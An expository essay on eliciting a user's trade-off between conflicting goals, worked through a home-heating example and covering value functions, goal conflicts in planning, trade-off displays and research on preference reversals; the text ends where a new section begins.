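# How to ask a person which of two conflicting goals matters more

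## What the system needs to learn from the user

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants by asking questions or by showing options and seeing which one the person picks. It is easy when the person wants only one thing and harder when the person's goals conflict, as when a household wants both warm rooms and a small heating bill. A thermostat or software assistant acting for that household can estimate how warm each setting will make the rooms and what it will cost, but it has to learn from the people who live there how much money a degree of warmth is worth to them.

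Economists studied such conflicts early. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* recounts how Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and Vilfredo Pareto in the 1890s described divisions of goods in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Many divisions usually meet that condition, which gives little guidance on how to choose among them. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, add that economists used their formulas for preference mostly to describe an idealised consumer, and rarely measured a real person's preferences to guide a choice. The usual starting point for the practical problem is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, which gave the first systematic account of how to question someone whose goals conflict. A manuscript version, Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives,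 Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), had already circulated at the research institute in Austria where they finished the work.

### Goals, options and one cold week

A goal (many authors write "objective") is something the user wants more of or less of, with no set target. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends wording goals as "maximise" or "minimise" statements because the exercise consists of trading some of one goal for more of another. An option is a course of action the system could take, represented in the decision only by its result for each goal.

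For example, a home heating controller might have three options for a cold week, and its user might have two goals, warmth and a low bill. The range of a goal is the difference between its best and worst levels among the options, here 4 degrees for warmth and €30 for the bill. To put both goals on the same scale, the controller scores the best level of each as 1, the worst as 0, and the levels in between proportionally. It scores the bill as "saving", so that more is better for both goals.

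| Option | Temperature | Cost for the week | Warmth score | Saving score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21°C | €60 | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 19°C | €42 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1w |
| C | 17°C | €30 | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies and found, among other tensions, that efficiency can work against health and that settings tailored to one resident conflict with the need to negotiate with the others. The example is simpler, with one user and two goals, but it is enough to show the difficulty.

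All three options are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is better on one goal without being worse on the other. A fourth setting that gave 20°C for €65 would fail this test because A is both warmer and cheaper, so the controller could reject it without asking the user. It can't rule out A, B or C this way. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter on decisions whose results are known in advance, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) reduce the remaining choice to one question: how much of one goal would the decision maker give up to improve another by a fixed amount?

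### The value function and its weights

A value function answers that question in the form of a single score for each option. The simplest kind, the additive value function, multiplies the option's score on each goal by a number, the weight of that goal, and adds up the products. With w as the weight on warmth, and the two weights adding up to 1, the weight on saving is 1 − w:

value = w × warmth score + (1 − w) × saving score

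Option B, for instance, has a value of 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w. With more goals, the formula has more terms. The best option is the one with the highest value. The controller already has every other number in the table, so it only needs to learn w.

The last column of the table shows that the best option depends on w. A beats B when w is greater than 0.6 − 0.1w, so w must be above 0.545. B beats C when 0.6 − 0.1w is greater than 1 − w, so w must be above 0.444. C is therefore best below 0.444, B is best between 0.444 and 0.545, and A is best above 0.545.

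Few people have ever thought about their w. The same preference also has a form in everyday units, the trade-off rate, which here is the number of euros the user would pay for one more degree. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one goal to make up for getting less of another. To get from the weight to the rate, spread each weight over its range. The weight w covers 4 degrees, so one degree is worth w/4. The weight 1 − w covers €30, so one euro is worth (1 − w)/30. Dividing the first by the second gives

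trade-off rate = 7.5 × w / (1 − w) euros per degree

At w = 0.545 this comes to €9 and at w = 0.444 to €6. The table gives the same figures without a formula. Going from B to A buys 2 degrees for €18, or €9 a degree, and going from C to B buys 2 degrees for €12, or €6 a degree. A user who would pay more than €9 for a degree should get A, one who would pay less than €6 should get C, and everyone in between should get B.

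So the controller needs only a rough estimate of w. A user who would pay €12 a degree and a user who would pay €50 both get option A, so a question to distinguish them would not change this week's choice. Small differences matter near a threshold. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) has a worked example in which the top two of four options swap places when the analysts raise one weight from 50 to 60 per cent and cut two others by five points each.

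The first of the formula's two assumptions is that every degree is worth the same. If going from 17°C to 19°C stops the user shivering and going from 19°C to 21°C lets them take off a jumper, the user has two trade-off rates and the controller needs a curved warmth score instead of a straight one. The guidance accepts a straight line for quick work but recommends more elaborate value functions where returns diminish. A straight line can also exclude a good compromise. If B cost more than €45 but less than A, it would still be Pareto-optimal, and a user who cared mainly about the first two degrees might well want it, but no value of w would put it first.

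The other assumption is that the worth of a degree does not depend on the size of the bill. The guidance overstates this condition by requiring that performance on one criterion have no causal influence on performance on another. Taken literally, that would rule out the heating example, where the same fuel warms the room and raises the bill. The formula still works for goals linked in this way. It fails when the amount the user is willing to pay for warmth changes with the bill, for example because anything over €50 means skipping another payment. The guidance does give a useful warning sign of this, which is that the person answers a question about one goal with "it depends on" another.

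### Ranking goals and ranking outcomes

Asking the user whether warmth or cost matters more may not tell the controller which option to choose. Suppose the user answers warmth, and the controller reads this as w above 0.5. That rules out option C, which needs w below 0.444, but leaves A and B. A user with w = 0.52 and a user with w = 0.6 would both truthfully answer warmth, but B is better for the first (0.548 against 0.52 for A) and A is better for the second (0.6 against 0.54 for B).

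Ranking the goals and ranking the outcomes are different tasks. Two goals have only two possible rankings, while the three options can come out in four different orders as w rises from 0 to 1:

| Weight on warmth | Euros per degree | Goal ranked first | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.444 | below 6 | saving | C, B, A |
| 0.444 to 0.5 | 6 to 7.50 | saving | B, C, A |
| 0.5 to 0.545 | 7.50 to 9 | warmth | B, A, C |
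| above 0.545 | above 9 | warmth | A, B, C |

The rankings of the goals in the two middle rows are opposite but lead to the same choice, while the bottom two rows share a ranking and lead to different choices. The controller has to choose an option, so it needs the last column, which the ranking only partly determines.

A worse problem with the question is that it leaves out the ranges. A weight compares the full range from worst to best on one goal with the full range on the other, so it means nothing without those ranges. In the government guidance's example, a family buying a car surely cares about safety, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps to distinguish between them. Oppla, an online platform on nature-based solutions, likewise objects to asking stakeholders whether the economy or the environment is more important,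 because nobody can answer without knowing the scale of the impacts.

The heating example shows what goes wrong when a system ignores this. Suppose the user would pay €8 for a degree. With all three options available, the formula for the trade-off rate gives a warmth weight of w = 0.516, and the controller correctly picks B. Then a guest comes to stay and 17°C is too cold, which leaves only A and B. The ranges shrink to 2 degrees and €18. On the new scales, A scores 1 for warmth and 0 for saving, and B scores the reverse. If the controller keeps its stored weight, A gets 0.516 and B gets 0.484, so it switches to A and spends €18 on 2 degrees that are worth €16 to this user. The right warmth weight for the smaller ranges is 16/34, or 0.47. Saving now has the larger weight, even though the user would still pay €8 for a degree.

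This is a reason to store a trade-off rate, or at least to store every weight with its ranges. But people may not be able to state a rate when asked. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) point out in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* that people find it difficult to give exact numbers and often form a preference only while answering.

### When one goal comes strictly first

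Everything so far assumes that enough of one goal can make up for a loss on the other, but a user might reject that. A user who says "Warmth first, and money only if the temperature is the same" has a strict priority order, in which no gain on the lower goal makes up for any loss on the higher one. This is called a lexicographic order, after the dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words that share the first letter.

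A ranking of the goals is enough for such a user. The controller picks A if warmth comes first and C if saving does. But a user who puts warmth strictly first must choose A whether it costs €60 or €600, as long as no other option is equally warm, and must accept any increase in the bill for a tenth of a degree. If the controller measures temperature finely enough, two settings will almost never be exactly equally warm, so cost will almost never affect the choice. Putting saving strictly first leads to the cheapest setting, which in most homes means turning the heating off.

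An obvious fix, treating small temperature differences as ties and letting cost decide those, can make the controller's preferences circular. Suppose it counts any difference under 3 degrees as a tie, a generous margin chosen so that the options in the table show the problem. B then beats A, because they tie on warmth and B is cheaper. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because warmth comes first and a 4-degree difference is too large to count as a tie, so every option loses to another.

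People who say that warmth always comes first seem more often to have a minimum temperature in mind than a strict priority. A parent with a newborn may refuse to let the house fall below 18°C but still weigh the price of any warmth above that. To handle this within the additive method, the Government Analysis Function describes setting an absolute minimum on the goal, removing the options that fall short, and trading off among the rest. A floor of 18°C removes C and leaves the choice between A and B, which still depends on whether a degree is worth €9. A strict priority for warmth would have picked A at any price. Before the controller accepts "warmth first" as a rule, it should find out whether the user would still choose warmth when a very small gain costs a great deal.

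### Asking before operation or during it

When the controller is first installed, the table does not exist yet because next January's weather and energy prices are unknown. The table does exist during the cold week, so the controller can sensibly ask different questions then.

If the system asks beforehand, the user only has to answer once. The Government Analysis Function notes that analysts in organisations sometimes do the same, fixing the weights before anyone has looked at the options, as when a public body writes the rules for scoring bids. It distinguishes a global scale, whose limits do not depend on the options, from a local scale, which runs from the worst option to the best, like the scales in the table. A question asked in advance has to use a global scale ("from 15°C to 23°C") or ask for the trade-off rate directly. Either way, the answer must cover weeks the user has never pictured,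 and €8 a degree may feel different in a mild November than in a February freeze.

In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) tried both approaches in 30 British homes over four weeks, with an electricity price that changed every half hour. One group used four sliders on a manual thermostat to set in advance how warm the house should be at different prices. As they moved a slider, the screen updated an estimate of the heating cost for 30 days, which gave them some of the information about consequences that an advance question lacks. Two other groups had thermostats that learned during use. Whenever someone changed the temperature, the software used the change and the current price to update its model of the household's trade-off between comfort and cost. One design treated each button press as noisy evidence, so a user might have to press several times to move the setting by half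 a degree. The other kept the user's setting for an hour and then went back to the learned one.

Once the options are known, the controller can ask the user to choose among A, B and C instead of asking for weights. This question is easier to answer, but the answer is less useful for future decisions. If the formula holds, a user who picks B has a trade-off rate between €6 and €9 per degree. The controller can then decide without asking in any week when an extra degree costs less than €6 or more than €9, but it will have to ask again when the cost is between the two.

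## Checking that the goals conflict and showing what each choice gives up

Before the controller asks the user to choose between warmth and saving, it should check that the user has to choose. Suppose the three options in the table all heat the whole house, and the controller finds a fourth that heats only the rooms in use to 21°C and costs €40. If the user doesn't care how warm the empty rooms are, this option beats both A and B. Only C is still cheaper, by €10, but it is 4 degrees colder, so the user now has to say whether a degree is worth €2.50, and the thresholds of €6 and €9 no longer matter.

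*Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case in office software. A system has to schedule a meeting, preferably in under five hours. It can do both if all the participants use its calendar, because the software can then collect their timetables itself. But someone who assumes that the participants must be phoned, which takes two hours, and the meeting scheduled by hand, which takes three, will think the goals conflict, because the total is exactly five hours.

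If the conflict is real, the user still needs to see it before ranking the goals. People may reconsider a goal that seemed important once they learn how many others it rules out (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, 2022). Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues surveyed tools for choosing among Pareto-optimal options in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023). They report that systems usually ask about preferences during or after the search for options, because people often form those preferences only while choosing.

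### Finding the smallest conflicts

Automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds software to find sequences of actions, has exact methods for finding conflicts between goals. They apply only to goals that a plan either meets or misses, so the controller has to turn warmth and saving into targets such as "at least 20°C" and "at most €45 a week". In the table, only A reaches 20°C and only B and C cost €45 or less, so no option meets both targets.

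This pair is a minimal unsolvable subset, which means that no plan can meet all the goals in the set, but if you drop any one goal, some plan can meet the rest. A minimal set can still contain many goals. For example, five goals form a minimal unsolvable subset if no plan meets all five but, for each group of four, there is a plan that meets them.

The user can resolve the conflict by giving up a minimal correction set, a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. This example has two such sets, {at least 20°C} and {at most €45}, so the user can give up either target and keep the other.

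Finding the correction sets takes more work when there are several conflicts. Suppose the user cuts the budget to €35, still wants 20°C, and adds that the house should reach at least 18°C. Only C is cheap enough, and it reaches only 17°C, so the budget conflicts with each temperature target separately:

{20°C, €35} and {18°C, €35}

A correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict, because no plan can meet all the goals in a conflict. Removing one goal from each is enough, since any set of goals that no plan can meet contains at least one minimal conflict. The controller can therefore list every way of picking one goal from each conflict, which gives {20°C, 18°C}, {20°C, €35}, {18°C, €35} and {€35}. The last set has only one goal because the budget appears in both conflicts. The controller then removes any set that contains a smaller one on the list, leaving {€35} and {20°C,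 18°C}, which mathematicians call the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. This matches the table, where the user can have A without the budget and C without the temperature targets.

The numbers of conflicts and corrections can both grow exponentially with the number of goals. A system with twenty goals can't list every conflict and correction, so it has to wait for the user to ask about something specific.

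### Answering "why not?" and "how could I?"

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) starts from the difficulty of eliciting a user's preferences in advance. In its tool, the user picks some goals to insist on, looks at a plan that meets them, asks questions about it and changes the selection. *A new approach to plan-space explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) proposed answering the most obvious question, why the plan misses a certain goal, by listing the other goals the user would have to give up to meet it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) added more types of question, gathered in an interview with future users at a manufacturing company, and a language model that lets people ask in their own words.

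Their example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so the only minimal unsolvable subset is {dinner, match}, and the correction sets are {dinner} and {match}. Shopping conflicts with nothing, so the system has no need to ask how much it matters. Suppose that the current plan includes the shopping and the match, and the parent asks about dinner:

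| Question | Set behind the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is dinner not in the plan? | {match}, from the conflicts | Dinner conflicts with the match. |
| What if I insist on dinner? | {match}, from the conflicts | You could no longer go to the match. |
| Can I cook dinner? | {match}, from the conflicts | No, not with everything else in the plan. |
| How could I cook dinner? | {match}, from the corrections | You would need to cancel the match. |

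For the questions in the top three rows, the system looks for conflicts that consist only of dinner and goals the plan already meets, and removes dinner from them. For "how", it looks for correction sets that leave dinner in place, and removes any goals the plan misses anyway.

Both routes lead to {match} here, but with more conflicts the answers differ. Suppose the heating user has a budget of €35 and the controller has picked A. If the user asks why the bill can't stay within €35, the conflicts give two separate answers, 20°C and 18°C, and the user could easily think that giving up one of them is enough. The correction set {20°C, 18°C} shows that the user must give up both.

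People sometimes misread conflict sets. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues report in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* that three users asked whether meeting one goal in a conflict rules out all the others or just one. The researchers answer "all", which is right only if it means that the user can't also meet all the others together. In a conflict of three goals, the user can still have any two.

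A planner searches for plans, and a separate program, not the language model, computes the conflicts and corrections. The language model (GPT-4.1-mini) suggests questions, matches each question to one of the fixed types and to the goals it mentions, and puts the resulting sets into ordinary language. It can also translate a new wish, such as never taking the children shopping, into a logical formula for the planner. Fouilhé and colleagues divided the work this way because they considered language models unreliable planners. Newer models may plan much better, but the exact search is still worth keeping because it can establish that no plan exists. A language model that fails to find a plan may just have missed it.

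The translation can still go wrong. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. They did not measure the accuracy of its summaries, so their check doesn't show how often it described a conflict wrongly.

### What the user studies tested

Fouilhé and colleagues tried the system on 131 people recruited online. The language model was used by 66 of them, and the other 65 used an interface with a fixed list of questions and template answers. Each person had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 goals. These goals produced 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. Each goal was worth points, or utility, and participants earned a bonus of up to £5 for scoring close to the maximum of 27.

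The average score was 20.8 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, a difference well within chance. Ten people in one group and nine in the other reached the maximum. The language-model group asked half as many questions (11.4 against 22.8), but they didn't necessarily need less information. The model turned a question like "Can I add any other goals?" into a separate query for every remaining goal, so their 11.4 questions became 41.7 queries on average. They rated the explanations as more helpful. People in this group who asked more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), though this may only be because keen participants did both. The template group showed no such correlation.

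Both groups had explanations, so this experiment can't show whether explanations help at all. The 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues can, because for each of its three planning tasks, 50 people could ask for an explanation of why a plan missed a goal and 50 could not. The tasks were delivering packages with limited fuel, organising a parent's afternoon and collecting data with a Mars rover. The last three columns give the p-value for the difference in average score between the two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect.

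| Task | Goals | Conflicts | After 9 min | After 18 min | After 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The group with explanations had the higher average throughout all three tasks. Its advantage was significant throughout the parent's afternoon task and after about 15 minutes in the delivery task. In the rover task, which had by far the most conflicts, the other group nearly caught up. Participants who had used the tool in an earlier task did better with the rover than newcomers, and the explanations seemed to help these experienced participants more, but the groups were too small to be sure.

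The explanations probably helped a little less than these results suggest. The researchers excluded people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, which removed about a quarter of the first-time users. They had no equivalent filter for the group that couldn't ask questions. Excluding the least engaged people from one group would raise its average even if the explanations were useless.

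A bigger limitation here is that participants in both studies knew how many points each goal was worth. The researchers had to give them something to aim for, but once the points are fixed, the best plan can be calculated, and Eifler and colleagues note that existing algorithms could have found it. So the experiments tested how well people find a good combination of goals whose values they already know, whereas the heating user has to decide what a degree is worth. An experiment on that would have to let people set their own values and record whether they changed them after seeing the conflicts.

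### Displaying trade-offs between graded goals

Telling a user that two targets conflict doesn't show how close each option comes to meeting them. The user who asked for 20°C and €45 learns that they conflict, but not that B misses the temperature by one degree and comes in €3 under budget. Many people would happily take B. In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann provide part of this information by computing the smallest change to a limit that would remove the conflict, such as a deadline one hour later. When goals can be partly met, the controller can also describe the nearby options directly.

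*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that explains in words what a plan gives up. Its example is a robot that crosses a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intruding on people. For each goal, the software looks for a Pareto-optimal plan that does better on that goal by at least a set amount. If the robot's plan is already the best possible on a goal, the software reports that. Otherwise, it fills in a template with how much the alternative would improve that goal, how much it would worsen others, and a statement that the gain is not worth the loss. For instance, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but add 0.4 expected collisions.

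If the heating controller had provisionally picked B, it could produce two such statements. Option A would make the rooms 2 degrees warmer and add €18 to the bill, while option C would make them 2 degrees colder and save €12. The controller would have to leave out the end of the template, because it has no information yet on how much the user values a degree. In an experiment, the explanations made people significantly better at judging whether the robot's plan was the best available for their preferences, and more confident in their judgement. This is closer to what the heating user needs than a high score with given points. The method also produces at most one comparison per goal, so its output stays readable, unlike a list of 224 conflicts.

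The usual alternative is a chart. With two goals, the software can draw a scatter plot in which each option is a point, with warmth on one axis and cost on the other, so the user can see how much more a warmer option costs. With more goals, it has to draw a plot for every pair, which means 6 plots for four goals and 28 for eight. *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations* (2019) calls this layout intuitive but notes that people can't see at a glance which options beat which. Osika and colleagues add that it is hard to follow the same group of options from one plot to the next.

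A parallel coordinates plot shows all the goals in one picture. Each goal has its own vertical axis, with better results higher up, and each option is a line that runs across the axes. In the heating example, A's line falls from the top of the warmth axis to the bottom of the saving axis, C's rises from bottom to top, and B's stays near the middle. Every pair of lines crosses, which shows that the goals conflict. The rejected setting of 20°C for €65 would lie below A's line all the way across.

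That is easy with three lines, but a problem with five goals can have hundreds of Pareto-optimal options, and Osika and colleagues show how cluttered the plot becomes. Highlighting the best option for each goal reduces the clutter but draws attention to extreme options that may suit nobody. Crossings are also visible only between neighbouring axes, so the order of the axes affects which conflicts the user notices. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) acknowledges that the format is harder to read than a scatter plot, even though it is the most common one for problems with many goals. Gao, Nie and Li (2019), in *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation*, compared six kinds of chart on standard test problems and found that none gave a full picture alone. A better chart may not solve the problem, since Osika and colleagues cite evidence that a person can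 consider only a limited number of dimensions at once. For the heating user, with two goals and three options, the plain table or the two sentences about A and C are probably enough.

*CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021) shows people who train classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) which of their objectives conflict. The user gives the training software several objectives, such as examples it must get right and examples it should ignore, and sets a weight for each with a slider. The screen has a row for every conflicting pair of objectives, and a Venn diagram shows which examples they share. Of 14 participants, 13 found the right conflicts, but the study had no comparison system, so it can't show how much the display helped.

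CACTUS flags contradictory instructions, such as an example that the user has marked both as critical and as one to ignore. These are not trade-offs either, because the user should correct them instead of weighing one side against the other. Das and Endert recognise that other conflicts appear only after training, when doing well on one objective prevents the classifier from doing well on another, but their software does not look for these. Users can discover them by moving the sliders, retraining and watching the scores for each objective, but one participant said that it was sometimes hard to know how to change the weights.

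## Why people cannot simply state what a goal is worth to them

The controller could try to learn the user's trade-off rate with either of two questions. In a choice question, the user picks between two options, such as A (21°C for €60) and B (19°C for €42). In a matching question, the user fills in a missing number, such as the cost at which 21°C would be exactly as good as 19°C for €42. A user who answers €58 would pay €16 more for 2 extra degrees, or €8 a degree. Since A costs €60, this user should choose B in the choice question.

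The principle of procedure invariance requires two equivalent ways of asking to put the options in the same order. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing two objects. A pan balance and a sliding scale show the same object to be heavier, and if they didn't, nobody would know what "heavier" meant. Likewise, if the user's answer depends on the form of the question, the controller has no single w to find. Slovic reviews some 25 years of experiments in which people's answers did depend on how the question was asked.

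### Choosing what is better on the main goal

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), used a problem about road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. The government could adopt one of two programmes:

| Programme | Deaths per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X saves 100 lives at $550,000 each, and programme Y saves 30 at $400,000 each. The choice depends on whether saving 70 more lives is worth another $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. When given this choice, 67% of people chose X.

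Other groups saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Anyone who gave X a cost below $55 million implied that X is not worth $55 million, and so should prefer Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X.

Tversky and colleagues concluded that the more important goal has more weight when people choose than when they match, which psychologists call the prominence effect. They think this happens because people look for a reason when they choose. "It saves more lives" is a reason they can easily defend to themselves and others, and it takes no arithmetic. That reason doesn't help with a matching question, where the person has to decide how much money the extra lives are worth.

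*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers a different explanation, which is that the main goal has more weight when people try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the main goal both when they chose and when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other. They did so less when they matched options or gave them a value in money, and rating scales came in between. Both explanations fit this result. Either way, the controller would not avoid the effect by replacing the choice question with a slider for how much better A is than B.

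Recent replications mostly support the effect, though each has a weakness. In *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis*, Maaravi and Heller (2021) gave 420 people in Britain the same figures in April 2020, but in pounds and with Covid deaths in place of traffic deaths. Only 47% of the control group chose X, so the original majority did not reappear. Choice and matching answers still differed, because 98% of the control participants who got the matching question thought £55 million was too high.

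Maaravi and Heller recommend that policymakers match instead of choosing, but their own figures cast some doubt on this advice. The control group filled in an average cost of £16.2 million for X, just £4.2 million more than Y. That values the extra 70 lives at £60,000 each, when Y costs £400,000 for every life it saves. People seem unlikely to stand by this figure. They may have started from Y's £12 million and adjusted it too little, as Slovic says people do when they set prices. If so, the matching answers understate the value of a life, and the choices may be closer to what people think.

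Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, asked people to compare two treatments. In one scenario, a cancer treatment costs a million Swedish kronor per patient and kills 1% of those who receive it, while another treatment kills nobody. Participants filled in the cost of the safer treatment that would make the two equally good, and later in the survey chose between them at that cost. Among Swedish adults, 90% chose the safer treatment, and 94% did so in a second scenario with a 2% risk of paralysis. Among experts on health-care priorities, the figures were 81% and 86%.

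The researchers had to exclude many people who priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, including 46% of the Swedish adults in the cancer scenario. A more serious problem is that the remaining participants had just said the two treatments were equally good, so neither choice contradicts what they said. Perhaps they used safety only to break the tie, and a slightly higher price for the safer treatment would have changed their minds. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how common the effect is, not how strong it is. They suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before the person switched.

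The heating user could show the same pattern. If warmth is their more important goal, they might answer the matching question with €8 a degree and still choose A over B, which means paying €9 a degree. The controller would then have two sincere answers that conflict, with the match favouring B and the choice favouring A. In a household short of money, saving might be the prominent goal, and the choice question would then shift the answer towards the cheaper option.

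### Prices that contradict choices

An older line of research compared choices with prices. A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *An Extended Replication in Las Vegas* (1973), studied reversals among the customers of a casino, with pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
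|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | −24 chips (1 in 12) | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 in 12) | −5 chips (10 in 12) | 9 chips |

Each chip was worth 25 cents. The customers first chose a bet and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, so knowing a customer's prices would hardly have helped anyone guess which bet that customer had chosen.

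Reversals can cost people money. An experimenter can sell someone the long shot at the high price they put on it, trade it for the safer bet they prefer, and then buy that bet back at the lower price they put on it. Some participants in an earlier study stuck to their answers and kept losing money this way without ever playing a bet.

The main explanation is scale compatibility, meaning that a feature of an option counts more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in money, so people who set one focus more on the size of the prize than on the chance of winning it. Slovic and two colleagues tested this by replacing the money prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect but not all.

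The effect also appears when no gambling is involved. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people considered a payment of $1,600 in a year and a half and one of $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose between them, 74% took the earlier payment, but when asked to give each a cash value, 75% put a higher value on the later one.

Scale compatibility suggests that the units of the controller's matching question affect the answer. Users may give too much weight to the bill when they answer in euros, and to warmth when they answer in degrees. Suppose the user who matched at €8 a degree is now asked how warm a €42 option would have to be to equal A, and answers 19.5°C. That makes 1.5 degrees worth €18, or €12 a degree. But units can't fully explain the prominence effect, since Maaravi and Heller note that the road safety problem produced it whichever number was missing.

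In a study by Irwin, Slovic and others, also covered in Slovic's review, participants chose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and stated how much money each was worth to them. Forty-one percent chose the clean air but put a higher price on the computer. Both effects may have contributed to this result, because clean air is the nobler reason for a choice and a better computer brings shop prices to mind.

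A similar disagreement appears in the feedback developers use to train language models. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score a model's responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, pick the better of two. The scores and picks disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This figure overstates true reversals because it includes cases where only one method gave a tie. Many of the disagreements may also be ordinary inconsistency, since one person's picks matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time. But people also seemed to judge by different standards, giving higher scores to responses with more information but preferring accuracy when they compared two side by side.

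### What practice and random error can explain

Economists had good reason to resist these findings, since their theories assume that people rank their options and choose the highest. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered real incentives, let people say that they had no preference and ran the sessions themselves, but the reversals remained. Others raised the stakes or put the cash on the participant's desk, but had little more success in eliminating the reversals.

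Two teams finally eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In one auction, people still showed the usual pattern in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. Practice may have helped them discover what they wanted, but the penalties would also teach consistency to someone who had no preference to discover. The heating user gets a bill only every month or so, and nobody exploits their inconsistent answers. The controller also has to act on the user's first answers, and even in the auction people's first answers showed reversals.

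A newer reply is that people's preferences may be stable and only their answers noisy. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unbiased noise can make choices and valuations (the paper's term for matching answers, including prices) disagree. Suppose that every user in a large group would pay €10 a degree. The 2 degrees between B and A are then worth €20 to them and cost €18, so A is better. Suppose also that their answers contain random errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of €10 when they choose and €2 when they match. About 58% will choose A, while 84% will give a matching answer that favours A, even though they all have the same fixed preference.

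If this noise is as likely to make answers too high as too low, a person who prefers A will still choose it more than half the time and favour it in more than half of their matching answers. With some further assumptions about how people differ, the same holds for a whole group, so the majority should favour the same option in both choices and valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues checked this in 747 experiments on gambles. They could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the 323 older experiments and 12% of the 424 recent ones.

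They point out that this test is weak because it uses only the two percentages from each experiment. The recent experiments collected both kinds of answer from the same people, which allowed a stronger test that assumes preferences and errors both follow a bell curve. With that test, they rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, though the rejections could also mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong. Contrary to what the earlier research would predict, choices made people look more cautious than valuations did in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half.

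Under these limits, unbiased noise cannot explain the road safety result. The majorities were on opposite sides (67% and 4%), and the 63-point gap is larger than the 50 points that such noise could produce even under the weakest assumptions O'Donoghue and colleagues consider. Noise might explain the Covid version, where X had minority support both times (47% and at most 2%). It might also explain the casino percentages, if the customers' choices between two bets with the same average result were close to coin tosses.

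Another experiment in Slovic's review makes it less likely that people were answering at random. People who had chosen the safer bet but priced the long shot higher also chose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between their two prices. Random answers would have made the four possible pairs of choices equally common. Instead, overpricing of the long shot explained nearly two-thirds of the cases. These people took the cash over the long shot, even though it was less than the price they had put on that bet. Only 10% of the cases involved circular preferences.

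### What the user has in mind before the question

If a user matches at €8 a degree but chooses A, what the controller should do depends on what was in the user's mind before the controller asked. Researchers disagree about what that was.

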